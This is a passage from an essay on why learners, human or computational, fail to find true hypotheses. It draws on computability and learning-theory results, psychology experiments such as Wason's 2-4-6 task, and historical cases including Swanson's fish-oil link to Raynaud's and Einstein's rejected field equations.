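The sequence is computable, because a program can carry out these steps by running the method to get each answer. But the method never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

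Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After $n$ digits, of which $k$ were 1s, it gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next digit is 1. To defeat the rule, we write 1 whenever this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The probability starts at one half, so we write 0. It then falls to one third, so we write 1, which returns it to one half. Continuing this way produces 010101…, which follows an obvious pattern. We could modify the method to recognize alternation, but the new method would have its own defeating sequence, and so would every later improvement.

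If the mind is a computation, as Rule and Piantadosi assume, then for any person there is also a computable sequence that they would fail to predict. Nobody could construct it in practice, because that would require a perfect simulation of the person. A friend might be able to predict that sequence, but there would be another that the two of them together could not. The same is true of the whole scientific community and its computers, if everything in it works by computation.

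This limit is on finding the true hypothesis, not on representing it. The rule behind the sequence is to do the opposite of what this person expects. A Turing-universal mind with enough memory could represent both that rule and the description of the person that it requires. The true hypothesis would then be in the person's latent space, but they would never settle on it without outside help.

### Learning every computable function

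Putnam's argument is about predicting the next digit, but in 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can find the rule itself. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, compare Gold's learner to a physicist who keeps taking measurements and revises a proposed law whenever one contradicts it. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it again, even if it cannot detect that it has succeeded.

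Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, states two of Gold's main results. If a program can list all the functions that might be true, one learner can identify any of them by guessing the first function on the list that fits the data and moving down the list when a guess fails. But no learner can identify every computable function.

The negative result has a simple proof. After seeing some digits, a learner has a current guess. If only 0s followed, it would eventually have to settle on a program that keeps printing 0s, and if only 1s followed, on a program that keeps printing 1s. Its current guess can't be right in both cases, so a long enough run of one digit or the other will make it change its guess. A program can find such a run by trying longer and longer ones, add it to the data, and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable,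 but the learner never stops changing its guess.

A hint can make it possible to find the right hypothesis. Zeugmann and Zilles discuss functions whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can identify any of these functions by reading that value, even though no program can list them all without including some whose calculations never finish. Every computable function also has a version with such a number in front. So a learner could identify every computable function if someone supplied the correct numbers, which is roughly what a teacher does for a student.

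In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg worked out how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity is the length of its own shortest program. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that Putnam's construction adds only a few instructions to the predictor it defeats, so every predictor fails on some sequence at most slightly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$. Legg also shows that a complexity slightly above $n$ is enough if computing time is unlimited.

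A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a short program can learn to predict a random string of a million digits that repeats forever, because it only has to detect the repetition. But no simple predictor can learn *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity. A learner can also become more complex after birth. An adult has absorbed a great deal of information from other people and from the world, and can learn patterns that the same person could not have learned as a newborn.

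Every learner that works by computation, human or machine, must therefore miss some truths even though a definite rule generates the evidence and another learner could find that rule. But these theorems don't identify any truth that every learner must miss. Legg notes that every computable sequence has a predictor that gets every digit right because the program for the sequence is built into it.

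### When data are plentiful but a fitting rule is hard to find

A learner may also have a small enough hypothesis space and plenty of data, but no quick way to find a hypothesis that fits. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) gives an example of this, which also shows how much the form of a hypothesis matters.

In a wood where each mushroom has or lacks each of 30 features, a rule for deciding which mushrooms are safe might have three terms, as in the imaginary rule "brown and spongy, or yellow and ringless, or small and growing on oak". A mushroom is safe if it satisfies at least one term. Each term can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are $3^{90}$ ways of writing such a rule, or about $8.7 \times 10^{42}$. For an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the sample-size bound requires only about 2,070 labelled mushrooms. Testing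 every rule at a million a second would take almost $3 \times 10^{29}$ years.

There is probably no method that is always quick, because Pitt and Valiant proved that such a method could also solve graph colouring, a notoriously hard puzzle. One version of the puzzle is to seat wedding guests at three tables so that no two guests who quarrel share a table.

To turn the puzzle into a learning problem, we invent one mushroom feature for each guest and add a safe mushroom that has every feature except that guest's. For each pair who quarrel, we add a poisonous mushroom that lacks only those two guests' features. If there is a good seating plan, then a rule with one term for each of the three tables fits all the examples. Each table's term requires the features of all the guests who are *not* sitting there. A mushroom that lacks only Ann's feature satisfies the term for Ann's table, so the rule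 correctly classifies it as safe. If Ann and Bob quarrel, they sit at different tables, so the mushroom that lacks both their features satisfies no term, and the rule correctly classifies it as poisonous.

Conversely, any three-term rule that fits the examples gives a good seating plan. So if a program could always learn three-term rules quickly, we could use it to solve any seating puzzle by setting its permitted error rate so low that it had to fit every example. A quick method for graph colouring would in turn give a quick method for every other problem in NP. The program can therefore exist only if RP = NP, which would mean that computers making random choices could quickly solve every problem in NP. Hardly any computer scientists expect this.

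The same rules become easy to learn if the learner may write them in another form. "Brown and spongy, or yellow and ringless" means the same as a list of four conditions that must all hold: brown or yellow, brown or ringless, spongy or yellow, and spongy or ringless. Any three-term rule can likewise be written as a list of conditions that each mention at most three features. With 30 features, there are only 34,280 such conditions. The learner starts with all of them, looks at safe mushrooms one at a time, and crosses out the conditions each one fails. The remaining conditions are its rule.

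This works because the learner can test each condition separately. It never crosses out a condition that belongs to the true rule, so any mushroom it accepts is safe, although it may reject some safe ones. The new space of rules is far larger, with $2^{34,280}$ possible lists, and the sample-size bound rises to about 475,000 examples. But at a million checks a second, the learner would finish in under five hours.

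So adding hypotheses to a learner's space can make a rule much easier to find, even if the space already contained that rule. What a mind can represent therefore affects how hard it is to find a given truth, although whether the space is bounded still doesn't determine how hard selection is. A person who can't find a hypothesis may be able to represent it but lack another form in which it would be easy to find. If people are Turing-universal, both forms are in their latent space, and the difficulty is thinking to switch from one to the other. Pitt and Valiant compare their result to the familiar advice to "try a different viewpoint or richer representation".

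A learner that uses the easier form may end up with thousands of conditions, which may predict very well without showing that a rule with three short terms would be enough. Finding a three-term rule that agrees with those conditions would, in general, be as hard as the problem the learner avoided.

### Rules that are hard to learn in any form

Some rules seem to be hard to learn however the learner writes them. Kearns and Valiant showed this in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, using ciphers that let anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key decrypt it. Suppose a learner wants to predict from an encrypted message whether the original ended in 0 or 1. It can make as many examples as it likes by encrypting its own messages. The true rule is also short, consisting of only the decryption procedure and the key. But if the learner found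 a rule, in any form, that reliably predicted the last digit of new messages, it would have broken the cipher.

This result is stronger than the one about three-term rules, and needs a stronger assumption. Certain problems must be hard on average and not just in the worst case, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains. Nobody has proved that any cipher of the kind Kearns and Valiant relied on is secure, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in other kinds of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in current use.

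### Worst cases and real problems

Many of these results are about worst cases, and the problems people face may be much easier. Levin himself says in *Hardness of Search Problems* that people often misread the theory as ruling out good methods for the hardest problems in NP. The worst instances may be extremely rare. Even if very hard instances exist, he writes, "those we could ever find might all be easy". Researchers have also found methods that are fast on average for a great many of these problems.

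There is a good reason not to draw large conclusions from the three-term rules. Pitt and Valiant say that their proofs establish difficulty only for particular distributions of examples. Those distributions encode another problem, such as the seating plan for a wedding, and the mushrooms a forager finds are unlikely to do that. Computer scientists have found fast methods that can handle far more than three terms when both the rule and the examples are random.

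The objection is weaker against the results about ciphers, which concern typical keys and messages. But cryptographers design ciphers to hide the rule, and there is no sign that the rules of nature are hidden in a similar way. It is also unclear how common typical-case difficulty is outside cryptography. Levin says that factoring large numbers seems hard in typical cases, but that this is unproven. He and others have shown that random instances of certain problems are as hard as random instances of any problem in NP, so if any problem in NP is hard on average, these problems are too.

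Putnam's sequence is even more artificial than a cipher, because he constructs it to defeat one particular learner, and that learner might never encounter it. But Putnam's theorem is that no computable method is guaranteed to detect every computable pattern, and one exception for each method is enough to prove it. The sequence's artificiality therefore does not weaken the theorem, though it does suggest that a learner can do very well without the guarantee if the problems it meets have the kind of structure it is good at exploiting.

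Real problems seem to have structure. Engineers can often test the parts of a machine separately, and a doctor can often treat one symptom without understanding the whole body. But structure helps only a learner that can use it. The three-term rules had a structure that made them easy to learn, but a learner that had to write them as three terms could not use it. We also know most about the problems that people have solved, which are probably easier than the rest. Nobody can prove how hard it is to find the true theory of cancer or consciousness, because a proof would require an exact description of the possible theories and the evidence, which nobody has.

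## Experiments on how people find hypotheses

Proofs about search apply to every learner that works by computation, but they don't show where people go wrong on ordinary problems. Psychologists can find out by setting problems whose answers anyone could understand. A student who misses a rule like "the numbers go up" can represent it, so either the student never proposed the rule or something went wrong in testing it.

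### Wason's 2-4-6 task

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers and the reason for choosing each set, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them and they could carry on, for up to 45 minutes.

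The rule was that the numbers must be in increasing order. Six students got it right the first time, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos.

A student who suspects that the numbers go up in twos might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. But that set also fits the true rule, so the answer doesn't help show which rule is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would be more useful because it goes up in ones, so learning that it fits would refute the guess. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while those whose first announcement was wrong tried fewer than four. The successful students' sets also often conflicted with ideas they had written down earlier. Wason counted 1.79 conflicts for every agreement among these students, but only 0.24 among the others.

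Trying sets that fit your guess can sometimes reveal that it's wrong. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "going up in twos" and tried 7, 9, 11 would have found the mistake. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, and Wason designed the task so that nearly every obvious guess would be. He showed that intelligent people can fail in this way, but not how often their guesses are too narrow outside the experiment.

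Thirteen students announced just one wrong rule, and ten of them gave the right one on their next attempt. Wason suggests that their early successes may have kept them from considering that another rule was possible. The other nine announced at least two wrong rules. One of them announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. When Wason rejected this, she tried three more sets and announced the same rule in different words, saying that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. She gave up after 45 minutes.

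Wason blamed poor testing. He pointed out that students can refute a rule by trying a set that breaks it, without having to think of a new rule. But a student who has only one rule in mind may see no reason to try such a set, so failing to think of other rules can also lead to poor testing.

### What people leave off the list

People can also fail to notice that a list of hypotheses is incomplete. Engineers draw diagrams called fault trees, which have a branch for each kind of possible failure. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of how people judge such diagrams, which they also describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, plus a final one for "all other problems".

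Ninety-three students saw the whole tree and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Their instructions said that the branches shown probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the whole tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. Students who saw a tree without the three named branches put 14% under "all other problems", but would have put about 46.8% there if they had allowed for what was missing.

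| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, whole tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, whole tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

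The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only somewhat better. They can't have lacked the concept of a faulty ignition, since the mechanics who saw the whole tree blamed the ignition for a quarter of all failures.

"All other problems" is a catch-all, like the one Shimony recommended, and these people gave it far too low a probability. In a second experiment, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start than people who saw the full tree did.

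People may put too little under "all other problems" because they don't think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. Someone who thinks of a fault in the starting system might be unsure where it belongs and count it as a battery problem (ambiguity), or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Either way, they would put too little under "all other problems" even though they had thought of the missing cause, so the shortfall in the table may exaggerate how much people failed to propose.

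Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also report in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012) that people thought a kind of fault more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Nothing about cars had changed, so the diagram must have affected which causes people thought of or how much weight they gave them.

### Sampling a few hypotheses

Dasgupta and colleagues explain many errors of this kind by supposing that people approximate Bayes' rule with a small sample of hypotheses. The sum in Bayes' rule is impossible to calculate if the space is very large, but statisticians avoid it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The learner starts with one hypothesis, changes it slightly, and multiplies prior by likelihood for both versions. If the new version scores higher, the learner moves to it. If it scores a quarter as much as the old one, the learner moves with a probability of one quarter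 and otherwise stays. After the learner repeats this enough times, the fraction of steps spent on each hypothesis will be close to its posterior probability.

After only a few steps, however, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose someone estimating a quantity starts at 20 because another person just mentioned that number. If each step changes the estimate by at most 3, five steps can't take it past 35, even if all the evidence points to 50. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a similar model in which anchoring appears when the learner stops sampling too soon.

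The same idea could explain the fault-tree results. A person who reads "battery" and "fuel system" starts from those hypotheses and thinks of others close to them, such as a corroded terminal or a blocked fuel line. A broken ignition switch may be too many steps away for the person to reach. Dividing a branch in two gives the person an extra starting point, so more causes of that kind come to mind. The review *Noise in Cognition* notes that researchers have also used dependence on the starting point to explain why the probabilities people give to the parts of an event often add up to more or less than the probability they give to the whole.

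This account fits the selection claim well. The learner's latent space may contain every hypothesis, and with unlimited time the learner would give each its proper weight, but people stop after a few. Stopping early may be sensible, since each extra hypothesis takes time to consider. The account's main weakness is that researchers can't observe the sampling directly. They infer it from people's errors, which a different process might also produce.

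### Learning rules from examples

The car problem has only a few broad kinds of answer. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) examines how people find a rule among far more possibilities. The researchers wrote 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. Participants saw a list, typed what they thought the rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. Each participant did this 11 times for each of ten rules, with all the earlier examples still on the screen. The researchers analysed data from 392 people, about 16 per rule, after excluding 106 others who seemed not to be trying.

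One rule turned [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone worked out within three examples that it repeats each number. Another rule was much harder:

- [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]
- [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]

The rule gives the third, second and first numbers in the list, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half the people who tried to find it never did.

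Rule and colleagues looked most closely at 100 of the rules. People's predictions for these were right 52% of the time on average, ranging from 4% for the hardest rule to 87% for the easiest. A blind guess would be right about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Within eight trials, everyone had learned two of the rules and no one had learned one of them. For the other 97, some people found the rule and others who saw the same examples did not. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and those with significant experience averaged 53%.

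The people who failed could very likely represent the rules, since other volunteers found them within minutes, so the experiment is good evidence that people differ in selection. The average of 52% is less informative, because the researchers chose the rules to be neither too easy nor too hard.

Rule and colleagues also built a program to explain how people find the rules so quickly. Most programs of this type search by making small random changes to a candidate rule. Theirs can also apply operations, called metaprimitives, that revise a whole candidate at once. One of these memorises the examples. Another compares two statements, keeps what they have in common, and puts a variable wherever they differ. To learn the doubling rule, the program can break an example into "for 1, write 1, 1 and then do the rest" and "for 3, write 3, 3 and then do the rest". Comparing these gives the rule, "for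 $x$, write $x$, $x$ and then do the rest".

The metaprimitives don't let the program express any rule it couldn't express before. But on average it found better rules in 5,000 steps than a similar program without metaprimitives found in five million. As with Pitt and Valiant's mushroom rules, how a learner writes its hypotheses greatly affects how quickly it can find a good one.

Speed matters because people don't have long to search. Half of all responses took less than 15 seconds, which is enough time to consider at most about 30 hypotheses if each takes between half a second and a second. The program still performed within the human range with only 20 steps per prediction, although more steps made it more accurate.

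People must have other methods too. The program got no predictions right for 12 of the rules, including reversing a list and finding its largest number. People were right well over half the time on both. The program could represent these rules, but its metaprimitives didn't help it find them.

### Five proposals or 500,000

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, replace most of this search with suggestions from a language model, GPT-4. Each hypothesis in their system has two parts, a description in English and a short program in the language Python that does what the description says. When a new example arrives, the system takes these steps:

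1. GPT-4 reads the examples so far and the current hypotheses, and suggests a few new or revised ones.
2. The system runs each hypothesis's program on the examples to see which ones it gets right.
3. It gives each hypothesis a weight by multiplying a prior, which is higher for shorter descriptions, by a likelihood, which is higher for programs that match more of the examples. The likelihood allows for a small chance that an example is wrong.
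4. It drops hypotheses with low weights and makes extra copies of those with high weights, then waits for the next example.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system uses GPT-4 to propose hypotheses and Bayes' rule to test them. They tried it on all 250 list rules. With only five proposals for each new example, its pattern of successes and failures was much closer to people's than that of Rule and colleagues' program, which considered up to 500,000 candidates. GPT-4 alone could not solve the problems and did not behave like people. The system also behaved less like people when it considered all the examples at once instead of one after another.

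The comparison across all 250 rules is not quite fair to the older program, because Rule and colleagues had tested it only on 100 rules that its small set of basic operations could express. But even on those 100, the new system came closest to people's trial-by-trial learning for 70 rules, while the older program and the all-at-once version each came closest for about half of the other 30.

A larger reservation is that counting only the five proposals ignores what GPT-4 had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of code. This training made it likely to propose the rules people tend to think of, so it began with something like the good order of hypotheses that Peirce attributed to instinct. The experiment shows that a learner with such an order can make very few proposals and still do about as well as people, but not how people acquire one from far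 less reading, or that they really consider about five hypotheses.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also used the system to explain why the order of evidence affects what people conclude. In an earlier experiment by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman, people saw numbers from an unknown category, one at a time, and said which other numbers up to 100 belonged to it. Those who saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and kept that hypothesis even as they saw more multiples of three. Those who saw the same numbers with 31 near the end tended to settle on "multiples of three" and disregard the 31.

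The order of the numbers makes no difference in Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihoods together, but it can matter to a learner that keeps only a few hypotheses. After 30, 31, 33, "multiples of three" looks wrong, so the learner is likely to drop it or never think of it. If later numbers support it, the learner then has to think of it from scratch. The system reproduced this order effect. People distracted during the task by having to memorise three other numbers stuck more firmly to their early ideas, and so did the system when the researchers cut the number of hypotheses it kept from 70 to 20.

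The researchers chose the examples in the experiments on lists and categories, but players of the game Zendo choose their own, as Wason's students did. A player builds an arrangement of coloured shapes, learns whether it follows a hidden rule, and then builds another. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used data from people who had built seven arrangements and then judged whether eight new ones followed the rule. Their system plays the game by having GPT-4 suggest several arrangements and picking the one that should provide the most information about its current hypotheses. As with Ashby's suspects, the ideal test rules out half of the hypotheses whatever the result.

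People were better at recognising arrangements that broke the rule than arrangements that followed it. The system had the same weakness, while GPT-4 alone did not. Giving the system more computation made it more like people up to a point, then less like them. This fits Dasgupta and colleagues' idea that people use only a few samples.

The system's way of choosing experiments also suggests why Wason's students chose theirs so badly. An experiment's expected information depends on how much the current hypotheses' predictions differ. By this measure, every experiment looks equally useless to a learner with only one hypothesis, and 8, 10, 12 seems no worse than 1, 2, 3. To see the value of 1, 2, 3, a student needs a rival rule or at least a vague idea that some other rule might be true. Wason was right that a person can refute a rule without proposing another, but a rival makes it much easier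 to see which test to try.

### Children and an unusual cause

Experience usually helps people guess well, but it can make an unusual hypothesis harder to accept. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared adults with four- and five-year-olds on learning how causes combine. Often one cause is enough, as when either of two switches turns on a light, but sometimes two must act together, as when a bank vault needs two keys.

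The evidence may not settle which kind of rule applies. Suppose a machine does nothing with one object on it but lights up when a second is added. The second object might have worked alone, or the machine might need both. Someone who has already seen that this machine needed two objects at once has good reason to suspect that it needs both again.

The children learned the unusual kind of rule more readily than the adults. According to the blog Stochastic Scientist (2014), the adults tended to assume that each piece of clay worked independently, even when the evidence went against this. Adults know that some things need two causes, so they could represent the rule.

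A difference in priors alone could produce this result. Suppose that an adult begins with odds of 9 to 1 that one cause is enough, a child begins with even odds, and both see evidence that favours the two-cause rule by 4 to 1. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the child will think the two-cause rule 80% likely and the adult will think it 31% likely. If one cause is usually enough in everyday life, the adult will also do better than the child on most machines.

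*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers this kind of explanation, in which people become less open to new ideas as they learn more. It also considers whether young minds are naturally more exploratory and therefore less efficient. If so, the children may have proposed the unusual rule sooner, as well as giving it a higher prior. Under either explanation, the adults' difficulty was in selecting the right hypothesis.

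### Problems whose answers nobody knows

These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about selection but none about representational closure, because the researchers already knew the answers. Wason had a rule to check students' numbers against, and Rule and colleagues had a program for each of their lists. If there is a truth that no human mind can represent, no human experimenter can set it as a problem or mark the answers. People would make the same mistakes with 2, 4, 6 whether the human latent space was complete or had enormous gaps.

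The experiments also differ from scientific work. Most participants worked alone for about an hour, on puzzles that the designers expected at least some people to solve. Scientists may work on a problem for decades, with instruments and colleagues, and they can't be sure that it has a solution they would recognise. If they miss a rival hypothesis, someone else may propose it. The experiments show how selection goes wrong, but we can't infer from them how many truths science has missed for that reason.

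### When proposal and representation are hard to separate

To find out whether a person cannot represent a known truth or only failed to propose it, you can tell them the hypothesis and see whether they can use it. Brockbank and Walker did something close to this when they asked students to rate the rule about fishing lures, and most students saw its merits. Anyone who hears Wason's rule can immediately say whether 5, 9, 40 fits it.

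The results are less clear for complicated hypotheses. A list rule might, for example, rearrange forty numbers in no particular pattern. A person with the rule on paper could follow it line by line, but could not hold it all in mind, and so would have little chance of thinking of it without writing parts of it down. In this case, the person fails to propose the rule because of a practical limit on what they can represent. Chunking might make the rule easier both to hold in mind and to think of, if the person found a good name for part of it. Parab doubts whether one can separate how a mind with limited resources represents concepts from how it learns them. The metaprimitives are a good example, since they are part of the language in which the program writes its hypotheses and also the reason it finds them quickly.

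People may also be able to use a hypothesis before they can state it. Wason cites experiments from 1920 and 1932 in which people applied a concept correctly before they could put it into words. A student who announces the wrong rule may therefore have a better one partly in mind. Rule and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring predictions instead of descriptions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system can't represent hypotheses that people can use but not state, because each of its hypotheses must have an English description. They accept that it is probably a poor model of quick judgements that people can't explain.

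The distinction is still useful because the two failures need different remedies. A mechanic who forgot to consider the ignition needs only a reminder. Someone who has read a rule and still can't work with it needs better notation, more memory or a different way to divide the rule into parts, because hearing it again won't help.

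## Cases from the history of science

Historians can study why scientists took as long as they did to solve a problem. Sometimes nobody had thought of the true hypothesis. At other times somebody had thought of it but wrongly rejected it, or the evidence needed to distinguish it from its rivals did not exist yet.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up, so the fingers turn white and numb. By the mid-1980s, a few medical articles had reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. Other articles had reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Don Swanson put these findings together in 1986 and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, according to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such connections. *A systematic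 review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets, the blood cells that form clots, clump more in people with Raynaud's, and that fish oil makes them clump less.

Swanson, an information scientist and not a doctor, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on Raynaud's and similar blood changes. He found that nothing in their references connected the two groups, and called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that researchers in the separate fields were unaware of each other, and that Swanson found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

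DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients daily capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, without the patients or the researchers knowing which, and timed how long the patients could stand the cold before an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 minutes to 46.5. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, seemed to benefit. Among them, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 patients on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

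Swanson took the trial as support for his method, but the trial was small. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least five of the six were in the fish-oil group.

Nobody had proposed this hypothesis before, although any medical specialist could have understood it and the observations that suggested it were already in print. New data were needed only to test it.

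The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's was not easy to pick out, even though the observations behind it were already in print. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many related topics they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and on a more refined measure it came 1,512th. Swanson had not searched this way, so the result is not a criticism of his method. But someone working down the first list would have had to consider a thousand other ideas before reaching his, so picking it out of the list would still have required about ten bits of selection.

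### Einstein's rejected equations

Albert Einstein wrote down nearly correct equations for gravity in the winter of 1912–13, rejected them, and came back to them three years later. Historians know this from reconstructing his private notebook line by line.

In general relativity, gravity is a curvature of space and time. The metric, a set of ten numbers at each point, converts differences in coordinates into distances and durations. The field equations relate the metric to the matter present and replace Newton's law of gravity. By late 1912 Einstein had the metric and was looking for the field equations.

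Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him the Riemann tensor, a formula for curvature, and Einstein built several candidate equations from it. The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn note in *Physics Today* (2015) that one page of the notebook contains the equations he published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final version. According to *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts*, he had also examined an approximate form of the final equations, for weak gravity.

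Einstein required his equations to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak, and to conserve energy and momentum. He assumed that in weak, unchanging gravity only one of the ten numbers describing the gravitational field could vary from place to place, but others vary too. The historian John Norton notes that this mistake was enough to prevent Einstein from recovering Newton's law in the modern way.

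Janssen and Renn emphasize another mistake. Physicists can describe the same curved space with different coordinates, much as mapmakers can draw the same country on different projections. To compare the new equations with Newton's, a physicist chooses coordinates in which most of the extra terms disappear, but this is only for convenience, and other problems call for other coordinates. On Janssen and Renn's account, Einstein made the choice part of the theory. His equations then failed in rotating coordinates. He needed them to work there because he wanted to treat the force that pushes people outwards on a roundabout as a kind of gravity.

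Norton holds the minority view that Einstein knew he was free to choose his coordinates but went wrong by treating coordinate systems as physically real. Weinstein (2019), in *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913*, reviews these and other explanations and considers the question still open. Weinstein also quotes a letter in which Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert that the hard part had been recognizing the equations as "a simple and natural generalization of Newton's law", not finding them.

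In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested it on Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and Newton's theory left 45 seconds of arc per century of this movement unexplained, give or take 5. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Janssen and Renn describe the calculation in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021). Einstein first got 1,821 seconds instead of the theory's correct value of 18, because he had made the sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass.

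Einstein kept quiet about the 18 seconds and went on working on the theory for more than two years. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable. A prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory, but with a prediction of 18, some other effect might have accounted for the rest.

In September 1915 Einstein realized that the *Entwurf* theory didn't work in rotating coordinates, and in October he found a flaw in his November 1914 argument that no other equations would do. He needed no new observations to find either problem. He then redefined the gravitational field in a way that fitted equations he had earlier rejected, and on 18 November he showed that his new theory gave the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's perihelion advance that Newtonian gravity couldn't explain.

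Einstein's problem in developing general relativity from 1912 to 1915 was testing his hypotheses, not a lack of data. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) contrasts this with special relativity, which Einstein found by working out the implications of many nineteenth-century results on electricity and magnetism. For general relativity, perhaps the most important observation was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which physicists had known since the seventeenth century.

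This history also matters for Yudkowsky's defence of Einstein's confidence. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein had reached general relativity without making any mistake that he needed more experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Einstein had taken a long detour through an earlier theory, and had abandoned it partly because its prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Einstein did later give that prediction of 18 seconds as one of his reasons, but he had known about it since 1913, so Mercury probably did less to change his mind than Aaronson's comment suggests.

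Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks of the right theory probably has enough evidence to be sure of it. By his arithmetic, going from a plausible theory to near certainty takes only a few more bits of evidence. Einstein may well have had enough evidence in 1912, but he rejected the right equations and grew more confident in the wrong ones. He took three more years to become sure of the right ones, even though he already had nearly all the observations he needed.

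### Building the mathematics first

Isaac Newton could not have written Einstein's equations, because the mathematics they require did not exist. Someone in 1700 could have said that space is curved, but the idea would have been too vague to test. People then understood curvature as the way a line or surface bends within the space around it, and space has nothing around it to bend in.

In the 1820s Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that surveyors could measure the curvature of a surface without leaving it. On a globe, for example, we can draw a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. It has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 of a flat triangle. Bernhard Riemann extended the idea to spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and by 1901 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed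 a system for calculating with it.

*Research Notes*, by the editors of Einstein's papers, says that he did not know this work until he asked Grossmann for help. In the early pages of the notebook, he tries older methods. Norton observes that Einstein worked out one of the new system's basic operations from physics alone, but the Riemann tensor appears only later, with Grossmann's name beside it.

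One could describe the new mathematics as enlarging the space of hypotheses, or as a stage in a long search of a space people already had. If Perfors is right that learning never adds to the latent space, it must have been a search. Another reason to think so is that university students, who have the same kind of brain as Newton, now learn general relativity in a few years, and Newton presumably could have too. The search was unusual, however, because geometers did much of the work without trying to explain gravity.

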